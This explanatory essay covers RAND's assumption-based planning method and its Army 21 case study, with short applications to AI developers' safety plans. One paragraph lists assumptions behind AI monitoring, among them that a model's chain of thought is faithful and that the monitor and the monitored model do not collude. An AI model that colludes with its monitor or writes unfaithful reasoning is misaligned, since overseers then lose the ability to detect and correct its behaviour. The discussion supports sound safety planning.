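# Assumption-based planning and the load-bearing assumptions of AI safety plans

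## How assumption-based planning works

Assumption-based planning is a method for testing an organisation's existing plan. Its users identify what the plan assumes about the future, pick out the assumptions whose failure would upset it, and decide what to watch for and what to do in the meantime. According to Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), James Dewar and Morlie Levin started work on the method for the US Army in 1987 at RAND, an American non-profit research institution that ran the Army's centre for studies and analysis, the Arroyo Center. The Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends into one "most likely" world. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in an earlier report also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, accept that this approach is sound when the projected world has, say, at least an even chance of coming about. In very uncertain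 times, even the likeliest projection may have a much smaller chance than that, and preparing for it alone is a bad bet. The fall of the Berlin Wall, two years after the work began, greatly increased the Army's interest in the method.

Companies that build advanced AI, and their advisers, face similar uncertainty. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research asked what a company should do if it expected to have, by 2027, an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI laboratory. His question presupposes short timelines, the view that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) or artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) may arrive within a few years. His outline of an answer assumes that much stays the same, with no major change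 in governance or in the basic way developers train their models. He had found earlier attempts not detailed enough, including a 2022 "nearcast" by Holden Karnofsky, who uses the term for answering strategic questions on the premise that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. Such plans depend heavily on their assumptions, and Hobbhahn writes that a better version of his would make them explicit. AI developers' official safety policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, includes a mark for how clearly a developer outlines the assumptions essential to its policy's success. One developer got 50 per cent. It had written that its safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) would need many assumptions, but had not specified them.

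Dewar and colleagues divide the method into five steps: identify the important assumptions, identify which of them are vulnerable, define signposts, define shaping actions, and define hedging actions. The 2002 book keeps these steps but makes two changes. Planners first list all the assumptions they can find and then pick out the ones that matter, which the book calls "load-bearing" instead of "important". The new term is better because it suggests that the plan could fail if one of these assumptions does. Dewar explains the steps with an everyday plan to have a quiet dinner for two on Friday, on the patio of a nice restaurant, with someone the planner is anxious to please.

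### Finding what the plan rests on

An assumption, in RAND's sense, is a claim about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. The dinner plan rests on many assumptions, including that both people are free on Friday, the restaurant has a patio table, the evening stays warm and dry, the car runs, and the planner can pay.

Dewar and colleagues deliberately defined an assumption without regard to whether it is true. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" looks like a fact, but it is a judgement because analysts get such a number by indirect measurement. Other claims cause arguments because one person considers them judgements and another vehemently insists they are facts. If facts were exempt, anybody could protect a cherished belief from scrutiny by calling it a fact, so RAND's definition puts both facts and judgements on the list.

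An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, which is narrower than being important in the everyday sense. In a plan for dinner on Friday, the assumption that the guest is free is load-bearing, because the dinner won't happen otherwise. The assumption that the kitchen still makes a particular dessert is not, even if the planner cares about it a great deal, because the dinner would go ahead as planned without it.

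RAND also sorts assumptions into four kinds by how openly a plan states them, which is useful because each kind calls for a different sort of search. Explicit assumptions are written in the plan. They are *directed* if a higher authority told the planners to make them, as when Army planners are told to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years. They are *elected* if the planners chose them, as when they decide to suppose that no major nuclear exchange occurs in the period. Implicit assumptions are not written in the plan, either because the planners haven't noticed them (*unrecognised*) or because the planners know about them but have left them out (*suppressed*). RAND's example of a suppressed assumption comes from an Army doctrine paper, which took for granted that the United States would still have a separate Army 15 years later, presumably because an Army staff would not want to raise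 the question. In the dinner plan, a suppressed assumption might be that the guest likes the planner. The unrecognised assumption is that the guest will love the restaurant's seafood menu, when the guest may be allergic to seafood.

RAND takes no position on whether suppressed assumptions should be discussed openly, but it advises planners to review them occasionally, in private if necessary.

To find assumptions that nobody wrote down, Dewar and colleagues suggest reading the plan for statements about what the organisation will do, and paying more attention to those that express choices than to those that express qualities. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" expresses a quality. Few armies would aim for anything else, so the sentence reveals nothing about the world its writers expected. "We will stress offensive operations" expresses a choice. The Army could have stressed defence,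 so somebody must have believed something about future wars that made offence look better, and the planner's job is to find out what. In the dinner plan, "on the patio" is a choice that rests on an assumption about the weather, whereas "a lovely evening" reveals no assumption.

AI safety policies can be read the same way. A promise that an automated monitor will watch a model for bad behaviour is a choice, whereas a promise of "robust safeguards" expresses a quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists some assumptions the monitoring promise may depend on: that the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts) is faithful, that the people who test the monitor by attacking it are expert enough, and that the monitor and the model do not collude.

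A plan's owners may well deny that it rests on an implicit assumption, and a single sentence from the plan isn't enough to show that it does, so RAND calls for a weight-of-evidence argument. The planner notes each place where the documents rely on the assumption, works out how the plan would suffer without it, and notes the lack of any guidance on what to do if the assumption fails. Interviews with the plan's developers help, as do speeches, testimony, earlier studies that led to the plan, and comments in meetings. For an Army plan that was still incomplete, Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) added a step called "rationalization", in which the planner tries to connect the plan's recommended actions to its assumptions about the future. An action that doesn't connect to any of them is a good place to look for an unstated assumption.

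Dewar describes two ways in which even careful people miss assumptions. First, planning can create new ones. For example, a manufacturer whose rival has cut its costs decides to rebuild its own plant in a novel way. The new strategy stretches its finances, so the company now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years, an assumption that was not in the original study of threats. Second, when a plan succeeds, an organisation may turn it into standard procedure and forget what had to be true for it to work. By then everyone accepts the assumption, and it is hard to challenge. As a remedy, Dewar suggests that the planners show their list to an outsider and explain that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. The outsider, who has not spent months on the plan, adds something obvious that they missed. Dewar writes that some of the most critical implicit assumptions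 are found this way.

Assumption-based planning requires a plan in which somebody has already made hard choices. RAND once tried the method on a ranked list of everything the Army would modernise if cost did not matter, and got little from it because the list covered nearly any future and so did not depend on any particular one. A real plan produces a long list of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues advise against trimming it early (though 2,000 is "clearly too many"), since the entries that look too obvious to keep may be old judgements that the organisation has come to treat as facts. If the list has to be cut, they want the organisation's leaders to take part.

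### Vulnerable assumptions and their signposts

Any assumption can fail given enough time, so the second step needs a cutoff date. The planning horizon is the farthest date that the planning effort considers, and an assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it before then. For the dinner, the horizon is Friday night. The assumption that the guest will be available is fairly safe if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday, but vulnerable if it is a first date.

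To find out what could break an assumption, planners collect what RAND calls elements of change. These are events or conditions that differ from today's, could plausibly come about within the planning horizon, and bear on the organisation and its plans. People misjudge plausibility when they underestimate how fast things can change, which Dewar and colleagues think is common among technologists. They also misjudge relevance. By RAND's account, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity with little to do with their trade, and lost the market to Japan. The hardest part is to keep asking what could happen, when analysts would much rather argue about what will. Outsiders help here for a different reason than in the search for assumptions. That search takes close knowledge of the organisation, but people without such knowledge may be better at imagining how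 the world might change.

One assumption can fail in several ways, and planners should write them all down. The Army used to assume that it would keep large forces in Europe. A hostile army could have overrun the continent, the Europeans could have asked the Americans to leave, or voters at home could have forced a withdrawal. Instead, the threat disappeared, which few planners would have put at the top of the list. If there are too many assumption-failure pairs to handle, RAND ranks them by risk, which is roughly the importance of the assumption multiplied by the probability that it fails within the planning horizon. RAND still prefers to cut as few pairs as possible at this stage. The European case supports this, since ranking by risk could have cut the failure that actually happened.

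A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. A Friday morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost for the patio. The guest's "no" is another, more conclusive signpost.

Clear signposts are hard to find because they have to be both unambiguous and genuine. Many of the most important changes, especially political ones, happen through a series of small events that could each be innocent, so planners have to collect instances for and against and judge how many add up to a clear sign. Some signals are deliberately deceptive. RAND's examples are a bank robber waving an unloaded gun and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. Because an assumption can fail in several ways, it usually needs several signposts, and planners should decide who will watch each one, which may mean asking another organisation.

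### Shaping and hedging

Two kinds of action follow, and people often confuse them. An organisation takes shaping actions now to influence whether an assumption holds, and hedging actions now to be better prepared if it fails. Dewar illustrates the difference with a car that has been acting up before a Friday trip to a restaurant. Taking the car to the garage before Friday is shaping, because a repaired car is less likely to break down. Arranging another way to reach the restaurant is hedging, because it prepares for a breakdown without making one less likely.

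Most shaping actions are ordinary precautions, such as phoning for a reservation or checking the petrol. RAND's definition also covers action meant to make an assumption *fail*. For example, a commander whose plan assumes that the enemy will come by one road may then devise a much better way to meet them on another, and so try to make the second road look attractive. Shaping can't change things outside the organisation's control, such as Friday's weather.

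Hedging is harder than shaping because it requires a second round of planning. The planner has to suppose that the breakdown has happened and plan the evening again from there, whereas shaping requires knowing only that a breakdown would spoil the evening. Dewar and colleagues point out that hedging treats a plausible failure as certain, and that the exercise works because of this pretence. People tend to keep refining their existing plan as long as the failure is only possible.

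The recommended method begins with the group writing a "world", a short fictional account of a future in which the assumption has failed, with just enough detail to make the failure vivid. The group then works out how the organisation would respond in that world. Finally, it picks out the parts of the response that someone has to do today for the rest to be possible later.

In the car example, suppose the engine will not start in the drive at seven o'clock on Friday. The obvious response is to borrow the neighbour's car, which works only if the neighbour has agreed, so the hedge is to ask this week. Fetching the keys is also part of the response, but it can wait until the engine fails. If the car instead breaks down halfway to the restaurant, the neighbour's car is no help, and the hedge is to join a motoring club that will send somebody out. A planner who had only written "car may break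 down" on a list might have found neither hedge, and would very likely have missed that there were two. RAND advises imagining one failure at a time unless a particular combination plainly matters.

This replanning is the most laborious part of the method. Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions all depend on the first two steps but hardly on each other, so an organisation can work on them in any order. RAND accepts that an organisation short of time might skip the hedging actions, at some added risk.

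A hedge can also do harm. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a person who meets a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce, so that the animal does not attack. Backing away is a hedge, since it gives the person a head start if the animal does attack, but it may also provoke the attack. A badly handled hedge can weaken an organisation's shaping action in the same way, because an opponent or ally who sees the organisation preparing for failure learns that it doubts its own position. RAND recommends preparing such hedges in absolute secrecy, or waiting until the signposts make clear that the shaping action is failing. But secrecy may not last, and waiting uses up time that the hedge may need.

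### The warning-time test

By this point the planners have more actions than the organisation can take at once. RAND uses the following test to decide which ones can safely wait.

1. Estimate the earliest date at which the assumption could plausibly fail.
2. Decide whether a signpost would give warning before it does.
3. If there would be warning, compare the length of the warning with the time the action needs to take effect. If the warning is long enough, the action can wait for the signpost. If it is too short, consider the action now.
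4. If there would be no warning, decide whether the action would still do its job if begun after the failure. If so, it can wait. If not, consider it now.

The wording is "consider" because planners only narrow the choice, and the organisation's leaders decide what to do and what to pay for. The test applies to both shaping and hedging actions. Here is the test applied to the dinner, with the plan made on Monday.

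| Action | Warning before the failure | Time the action needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the patio table | None: the last table simply goes | Minutes, but useless once the tables have gone | Consider now |
| Ask for an indoor table in case of rain | Friday morning's forecast, several hours ahead | One phone call | Can wait |
| Get the neighbour's permission to borrow the car | Perhaps none | Minutes if the neighbour is at home, too long if not | Consider now |
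| Join a motoring club | Perhaps none | Longer than a couple can sit at the roadside | Consider now |

Reserving the indoor table can wait only if we assume the restaurant will still have one on Friday, and a different guess would change the answer. The test is only as good as the estimates that go into it, which RAND writes require significant judgement by experts.

The latest safe date to start an action is the earliest date at which the assumption it addresses may fail, minus the time the action takes. Dewar and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose assumptions all look sound for at least ten years. One assumption may fail in 25 years, and the action that deals with its failure takes eight years. The organisation can therefore wait 17 years before starting that action and watch the signposts in the meantime. Another assumption may fail in 20 years, and the best hedge against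 it also takes 20 years, so the hedge has to start today. Signposts can't help in this case, because any later warning would leave too little time to complete the hedge.

So urgency depends on the gap between the two numbers and hardly at all on how near the danger is. An assumption that might fail in five years, with a remedy that takes one, is less pressing than RAND's 20-year case. The gap also sets a deadline for acting without warning. If the signpost has not appeared by the latest safe starting date, the organisation begins anyway. RAND wants the money set aside beforehand, so if an assumption may fail in 2000 and the hedge takes five years, the 1995 budget should include the funds. The same calculation sets the planning horizon, which need only reach as far as the longest action that has to begin today. In the example that is 20 years, even though the organisation knows of an assumption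 that may fail in 25.

The same subtraction applies to AI plans, although RAND did not have AI in mind. In 2025, Hobbhahn wrote on the premise that AGI was two to three years away. If a plan made on that premise has an assumption that may fail when AGI arrives, and the hedge against that failure takes four years, the latest safe date to start the hedge has already passed. Better signposts would not solve this problem. The planners can look for a quicker hedge, try to delay the failure, or admit that the plan has no protection against it.

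### Uncertainty about means and about ends

Whether Dewar and colleagues recommend the method depends on what the planners are uncertain about. When the Army plans for next month, its goals are clear and the near future is fairly predictable, so the remaining uncertainty is about means, or how best to reach those goals. Conventional tools such as trend extrapolation handle this well. An Army planning for 2050 (RAND was writing in 1993) is uncertain about ends, because by then it may have different enemies or a different job. A detailed schedule is then worse than useless, because it distracts planners from asking whether the goal will still make sense.

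In RAND's account, the boundary between means and ends moves with events, so means can't be equated with the short term or ends with the long term. For most of the Cold War, American planners could count on the Soviet Union remaining the main threat for another 10 to 20 years, so uncertainty about ends usually began 25 years out or later. When the Soviet empire collapsed, that uncertainty reached into plans that officers had thought of as medium-range and even short-range. RAND therefore sets the near boundary for using the method at the earliest date when a load-bearing assumption could fail in a way that other planning tools cannot predict.

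Short timelines can be read as a claim that the boundary has moved closer again. In Hobbhahn's sketch of the years after 2025, AI systems can do approximately every knowledge-based job by 2028. For anyone who takes that seriously, a company's three-year plan is uncertain about ends, even though most companies would call three years the short term. For anyone who expects AI to progress slowly, the same plan is uncertain only about means, and most of what RAND offers would not be worth the effort. The choice of planning method therefore depends on a view about timelines, and that view belongs on the list of assumptions.

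Assumption-based planning gives an organisation a set of signposts and a set of near-term actions, each tied to a particular assumption, so that when one assumption weakens it is clear which actions to revisit. A single worst-case scenario combines all the failures, so planners can't tell which preparations to drop when one of the dangers recedes. The method doesn't produce a forecast, because elements of change are things that could happen and a hedging world is a fiction that its writers need not believe in. It also doesn't produce a complete plan, which would include what to do if every assumption held until the horizon. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left that case out because planning for it is planning about means, and its detail would crowd out thinking about other ends.

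RAND built the method for an institution that is supposed to avoid strategic risks, and warned in its 1993 report that it may suit private firms less well, since they often have to take risks to earn money. An AI developer is a private firm whose plans may carry risks for everybody else, so RAND's distinction does not settle how well the method suits it. Dewar also acknowledges that no planner can identify every way a plan might fail. For example, a restaurant's kitchen crew may go on strike, or a meteorite may hit the building. He focuses on the assumptions that planners make voluntarily, because surprises from those should be the most avoidable.

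## Army 21: the plan for which the method was built

Army 21 was the US Army's attempt to work out how it might have to fight 15 to 30 years ahead. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command ran the exercise to learn what might have to change in the Army's operational concept, its general account of how it would fight a war. RAND's task was to find a better method than extrapolating trends. Since assumption-based planning works on an existing plan, RAND first had to decide which Army document to test.

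### Choosing the document

The obvious candidate was AirLand Battle, the doctrine then in force, which the Army had set out in a 1986 field manual. But the Army was about to revise that manual to account for changes in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe and for the Persian Gulf War. Dewar and colleagues prefer not to start from current operations in such a case, because people find it hard to think about a set of assumptions when one of them has already failed.

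They chose the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept instead. A team at the Army's Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, had written it to describe how the Army should fight up to 15 years ahead. The team expected battlefields without a continuous front line, where opposing forces would unavoidably mix. The enemy might come from anywhere, though more probably from a less developed country, and the Army would not have large forces stationed in the places that worried it most. The concept therefore gave long-range weapons a central role in setting up the conditions for a decisive engagement.

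The document was still a draft, and RAND admits that using it was somewhat premature. But it was coherent and had been defended in writing, and its authors had just finished it and were free to answer questions. RAND collected only documents published by September 1990. This cutoff proved useful because the Army soon renamed the concept AirLand Operations and began revising it again.

### The 23 assumptions

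RAND's researchers read the documents, drew out about two dozen assumptions, and discussed them with the concept's authors until both sides agreed on a list of 23. Fifteen were explicit and eight were implicit. They included the following:

- The Army will conduct joint operations with the other services.
- Some potential enemies will have large quantities of weapons as sophisticated as America's own, or more so.
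- The Army will prefer nonlinear operations (fighting without a fixed front), because these take advantage of its relative strengths.
- The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility.
- American long-range weapons will be militarily effective.

RAND was mainly interested in assumptions about things over which the Army had little or no control. An army can predict the future correctly but choose the wrong doctrine for it, or it can choose a doctrine that would have worked well in a future that never arrives. RAND was looking for mistaken assumptions about the future, so it left the merits of the doctrine to the Army.

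Many of the 23 assumptions were not load-bearing. For example, the concept assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, and the Army had spent much money and effort preparing to do so. But its operations would stay the same if it fought a war alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing by RAND's definition. The assumption that long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because if they did not work, the Army could not set up the decisive engagement and the concept would be in serious trouble.

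The documents did not state that assumption, and RAND expected disagreement over whether the concept made it. Showing that it did requires a weight-of-evidence argument, which here would include the lack of any discussion of what to do if the weapons fail.

Dewar and colleagues published nine of the 23 assumptions as examples, and concluded in retrospect that only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably load-bearing. If the same was true of the full list, most of the assumptions the plan stated explicitly could have been wrong without requiring major changes to it. Nine illustrative examples can't establish that, but they show why RAND works so hard to find unstated assumptions.

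### Asking what could change in 30 years

RAND next looked for events that could break these assumptions. It used a Delphi exercise, a technique it had invented for collecting opinions from a group without letting one dominant member sway the rest. People typically use a Delphi to bring experts to a consensus, but RAND wanted a wide range of possibilities, and particularly wanted to stop participants from extrapolating from the news.

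RAND therefore asked them to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that no major nuclear war had happened. They had to guess the Army's roles, missions and operational concept, which they could assume suited the new world well. Before guessing, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, none of which could depend on the answer to an earlier one. RAND then asked for the list of questions.

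The exercise ran for three rounds:

1. Each participant wrote ten questions independently.
2. RAND circulated everyone's questions, and each participant wrote a new set of ten in the light of them.
3. Each participant got back his own second list, ranked the questions, and explained how each one bore on changes in the Army's operational concept.

The questions served as the data, so the guesses did not matter. A person who asks whether the United States is still the world's policeman thinks that it might not be and that the answer would affect the Army. Dewar and colleagues remark that nobody asked whether the sun still came up in the morning. The sleep took away the participants' knowledge of recent events, from which they would have extrapolated, and the yes-or-no rule kept them to concrete features of the future.

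Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 completed the third round. All were at RAND, though almost half were active-duty officers on a fellowship. The others included analysts with experience in the State Department, the Defense Secretary's office and the Congressional Budget Office. RAND accepted that the sample was small and came from one institution, but was confident that it had captured much of the expertise it wanted.

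RAND also counted a change as plausible if the experts were concerned about it. This standard is easy to meet, but that does little harm, because planners who consider a far-fetched possibility only waste some effort. The more serious weakness is that the 14 colleagues may share the same blind spots, because a change that none of them thought to ask about could not enter the analysis.

RAND had no systematic procedure for matching the questions to the assumptions. The people who had run the Delphi discussed the matches with the people who had compiled the assumptions, and RAND acknowledged that the result would be biased. The discussions produced four pairs to carry forward, each with a secondary question that helped fill in the details of the future.

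| Assumption | Question that could break it | Secondary question |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability, in every kind of operation | Is the United States still the world's policeman, alone or predominantly? | Has the United Nations become cohesive and strong enough to enforce sanctions? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have a military force that could threaten the United States or its policy? | Is there a rival superpower, such as Russia, a rearmed Japan or an emergent Brazil, that can destroy the United States? |
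| AirLand Battle-Future will cover most of what the Army does | Did the Army take on more domestic missions? | Could severe threats to the global environment lead the United States to intervene? |
| American long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? | Do projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield? |

The two assumptions about weapons are similar but can fail separately. Parity depends on what the other side has, while effectiveness depends on whether the weapons still work. The United States could own more long-range missiles than any other country and still lose their benefit to a cheap countermeasure.

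### A world in which the long-range weapons fail

The Training and Doctrine Command then ran a three-day workshop on four worlds, one for each broken assumption. RAND supplied rough outlines, and participants with a range of military expertise filled in the details, worked out how the Army should respond, and listed signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Each group also had to agree whether its world would be good or bad for the Army. RAND was surprised that this was not always easy, since people generally resist any change.

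In one world, other countries had acquired weapons that cancelled America's advantage in long-range strikes. That advantage came from precision guidance and stealth, so the participants looked for signs that somebody was learning to defeat either. Their signposts were demonstrations of the relevant technology, the fielding of working systems, and the spread of those systems to more countries, all of which leave visible evidence. The time a country needs to go from a demonstration to a fielded system is also fairly well known, so the planners could estimate roughly when the assumption would fail. Dewar and colleagues suggest that intelligence or technology specialists are often better placed than doctrine writers to watch for such signs.

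The participants identified one more signpost, a war in which American long-range weapons plainly did not work. It would be conclusive but would come too late to help. RAND compares it to the surprise of anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. In terms of the warning-time test, such a surprise gives no warning before the failure, and an army cannot rewrite its doctrine and retrain its troops once the battle has begun. Dewar and colleagues conclude that this possibility is a reason to take some hedging action immediately, however good the other signposts are.

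The Army did not want this world, so the main shaping action was to concentrate research and development on keeping the weapons effective, and to spend "enough" on countermeasures and counter-countermeasures. This work could not wait for the signposts either, because by the time an enemy's first countermeasure appears, it is generally too late to start on an answer. RAND concedes that the recommendation may look obvious. The analysis added a link between the research budget and the Army's doctrine, so that anyone who proposed cutting the budget could see how the cut would affect the doctrine.

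Dewar and colleagues do not list particular hedges for this world, but they explain that the choice of hedge determines how the planners should write the fictional account. If the Army wants to restore its weapons, the account needs technical detail about the systems that defeated them. If it wants to change its doctrine, that detail matters less than what happens to an army that can no longer set up a decisive engagement. A doctrinal hedge might be to draft and rehearse a way of fighting that does not rely on strikes from a distance, though that example is not RAND's.

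### A world in which the Army loses its global role

Another group imagined that the US Army was no longer the "cop on the block". American dominance had faded gradually because of pressure on the federal budget, declining industrial competitiveness, efforts by multinational companies to redefine the national interest, and the rise of the United Nations. The UN still called on the American navy and air force for peacekeeping, but it used capable regional armies for operations on land. The US Army therefore had only a minor role abroad and a minor claim on the federal budget.

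The participants thought that such an Army would turn to domestic work, such as fighting drugs, dealing with civil disorder, policing the border, and serving as a national training and education agency. They redesigned it in three parts: a combat force of three to five divisions that could still fight abroad, a large body of reservists who would provide domestic assistance and training, and some active-duty troops who would train and maintain the National Guard and Reserves. Officers would rotate among the three. The group also described how to get from the existing Army to this one.

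Surprisingly, the group decided that this world was better than their own, so their shaping actions were meant to help bring it about. This is a real case of an organisation trying to make its own load-bearing assumption fail. Such actions were hard to find because the Army directly controlled very little in that world. An army can move its research budget, but it can't make the United Nations cohesive or decide what voters will pay for.

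The participants did identify hedging actions, but Dewar and colleagues don't itemise them. The hedges would be whatever parts of the three-part reorganisation the Army had to begin early. Giving some officers experience of domestic work might be one, since an officer's career takes decades to build and the reorganisation would need senior people who already understood the new job. (This is an illustration and not a finding of the workshop.)

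### Clear technical signposts and equivocal political ones

The participants had the most trouble finding signposts for this world. They proposed watching for a seriously worsening economy, violent unrest at home, and a debate about national service, any of which might suggest that the Army was turning inward. They also proposed watching the United Nations. Though they tried hard, they could not find any incident that would clearly signal that this world had arrived.

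RAND illustrates the difficulty with a UN intervention to stop a conflict that is just starting. The event would be genuine, since nobody has a reason to fake it, but one intervention wouldn't make the UN the world's policeman. RAND argues that even interventions in three of the next four conflicts, or in all of the next seven, wouldn't settle the matter. The UN had recently sent troops to Croatia when RAND was writing, which also suggested that it was taking on this role. But the struggle in Croatia was internal, so it was unclear how much the deployment meant for wars between countries.

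RAND's remedy is to keep a record of events instead of looking for a single decisive one. Each time the UN steps into a conflict in place of the United States, the planners write down a *corroborating instance* of the assumption weakening. If an event points the other way, such as the United States taking the lead again, they write down a *countervailing instance*. They then have to judge which collection of instances would amount to a clear sign. RAND offers no rule for this, and two planners with the same record could reach different conclusions. With a record, they are at least disagreeing about a list of events instead of a general impression, and they are less likely to forget the instances that do not fit.

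Technical signposts are reasonably clear, but an opponent can fake or conceal a weapons test. The political signposts in this world are difficult to misrepresent but hard to interpret. Technical signposts also give a rough timetable, because a country has to demonstrate a weapon before it can field one, whereas a decline in the Army's role has no such fixed sequence.

Dewar and colleagues write that a hedge which would badly disrupt current operations may have to wait for clear evidence that the assumption is failing. Reorganising the Army in three parts would be extremely disruptive, and its assumption was the one for which nobody could find clear evidence of failure. The Army could therefore hedge early against a technical failure with a relatively ordinary research programme, but it would struggle to justify the drastic preparations needed for the political failure until very late.

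The contrast comes from one workshop, and RAND does not present it as a general rule. It notes that clear political signposts sometimes exist, citing the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell's watch on the Soviet leadership in the 1980s. Planners can also ignore some apparent signposts. For example, planners who assume that the Army is primarily a fighting force might imagine a future in which it mostly cleans up after environmental disasters, including a nuclear accident. They need to know only that such an accident is plausible and that the government might call on the Army to help, not the early signs that a nuclear engineer would want to know.

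### What happened to the assumptions

In his 2002 book, Dewar presents the assumption about long-range weapons as one of the method's successes. He writes that identifying it as load-bearing and vulnerable led to changes in the doctrine, which then explicitly addressed the importance of the United States keeping its lead. He adds that the assumption has since become more secure, "if somewhat less relevant". Dewar is one of the method's inventors, and his account supports only the claim that the Army wrote down a dependence it had previously left unstated. It doesn't show that the method helped to preserve the lead, because the United States had strong reasons to invest in such weapons anyway.

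Dewar's account also differs from the earlier one in its date. He places the finding in 1987, but the 1993 report takes its assumptions from documents collected up to September 1990 and in one passage dates the concept to 1991. *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (Dewar and Levin, 1992) also analyses the assumptions underlying AirLand Battle-Future, which supports the later date. There are two possible explanations, neither confirmed. Dewar may be using the year the whole project began, since *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* (Dewar, Isaacson and Leed) dates RAND's work on Army 21 to 1987. Or RAND may have first noticed the assumption in an older text, since *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (Ben-Horin and Schwarz) had reviewed an earlier version of Army 21.

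The wording also changed. The 1993 list has one assumption that the United States will have "at least rough parity" in long-range weapons and another that its weapons will be effective. The book describes a single assumption that the United States will keep its lead. A country can lose its lead and still have parity, so the lead and parity assumptions would fail at different times and need different signposts.

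The assumption that Army 21 covered most of what the Army does held up less well. In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for the early twenty-first century. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed found that its most significant vulnerability was in "operations other than war", a category that includes peacekeeping and disaster relief. Force XXI relied on well-trained combat troops being able to switch to such missions if given enough time and training, and the Army expressed doubt in its own documents that this would be sufficient. Force XXI was a different plan, so its weakness doesn't prove that the 1990 assumption had failed. But the workshop had already built a world in which the Army's main work fell outside its concept for fighting, and five years later the Army still hadn't settled how to handle that possibility.

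## Later uses of the method and the evidence that it helps

Dewar and colleagues admit in their 1993 report that nothing anyone does in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works. Following one plan for years wouldn't prove it either, unless a competing plan ran in parallel. Suppose the Army uses assumption-based planning, spends more on protecting its long-range weapons, and finds 20 years later that they still work. The spending may have saved them, or no enemy may have come close to defeating them. When a shaping action succeeds, the failure it was meant to prevent doesn't happen, so that failure can't show that the action was needed.

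RAND therefore proposes a more modest test, whether planners find the method useful, and judges that assumption-based planning passes. By 1993 the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it, and its equipment and intelligence planners were studying it. RAND thought interest from outside the Army was too recent to judge. Nine years later, Dewar listed uses by the four largest American military services, planners in at least two foreign militaries, a large water district, a small specialty shop, a Fortune 100 company, and several parts of higher education. Many of these applications were proprietary, so outsiders can't check how they went.

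The fact that planners find the method useful is weak evidence that it improves their plans. They may like it because it lets them raise awkward subjects, or because they enjoyed the workshop. Organisations can also use the method to very different extents. Dewar and colleagues allow an organisation to stop after any step, and suggest that a strong visionary leader may need only the list of assumptions and their vulnerabilities. They also see value in listing assumptions purely to understand an organisation, without doing any planning. A count of users therefore includes both organisations that replanned around a broken assumption and organisations that only wrote a list. Still, planners in very different organisations thought the method was worth their time, and it can only help if people are willing to use it.

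### The plan that assumed nothing

RAND reported one application that failed, an attempt to test the Army's ranked modernisation list, which was drawn up with no limit on cost. The list was an early stage of the Army Modernization Memorandum, the Training and Doctrine Command's strategy for modernising equipment. RAND treated the list as a plan because the Army would have wanted to carry out all of it given enough money.

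The assumptions that RAND's researchers identified were too general to be useful, because the list covered almost any future. The researchers concluded that the list's writers had done an important part of their job well. The researchers could have disputed the ranking, but it would matter only if the army couldn't afford everything on the list.

The method depends on hard choices, which came later, when the Army cut the list to fit a budget and oversight agencies reviewed and adjusted it. The revised list reflected a much narrower view of what would matter. RAND judged that the list was now ready for the method, but the researchers describe no second attempt.

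Even a plan with a budget may be hard to interpret, because people rarely apply one coherent set of criteria when they make trade-offs. The plan may then rest on contradictory assumptions. Dewar and colleagues think part of the method's value lies in recovering these assumptions from the options the planners chose and the ones they gave up.

The failure also exposed a tension in RAND's advice. The method is supposed to be most useful for long-range plans made near the top of an organisation, but those plans have the least detail. RAND answers that a plan's suitability depends on how close it is to being carried out, with all the resource limits that apply at its level, rather than on how detailed it is. By the same reasoning, which RAND did not apply to AI, the method would yield little from a developer's promise to pursue every promising line of safety research, and much more from a decision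 about which research gets scarce computing power.

### Two success stories

The most recent example in Dewar's 2002 book is a manufacturing company that RAND advised in late 2000. Its plans appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning seemed taken aback when the advisers pointed this out, but then agreed that it was prudent to think through a couple of downturns. The market turned before the company had finished doing so. Dewar judged that the company was not entirely prepared for the downturn, but not entirely surprised by it.

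In this case, the method succeeded only at its first step. The advisers found an assumption that was load-bearing, vulnerable and apparently unrecognised, but too late for the company to do much about it. By the warning-time test, the company needed to start earlier. Dewar doesn't claim that the finding saved the company any money.

The other story, which ends better, is about the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which used its own scenario methods rather than assumption-based planning. Dewar and colleagues take it from Peter Schwartz's account and retell it to illustrate signposts and hedges. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The case for building it assumed that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. European countries had informally agreed to open no more than 35 per cent of their gas and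 oil markets to the Soviet Union. If relations improved, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas could bring prices down.

Shell's planners wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and opened up to the West. They then identified people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, which was a clear political signpost for the scenario.

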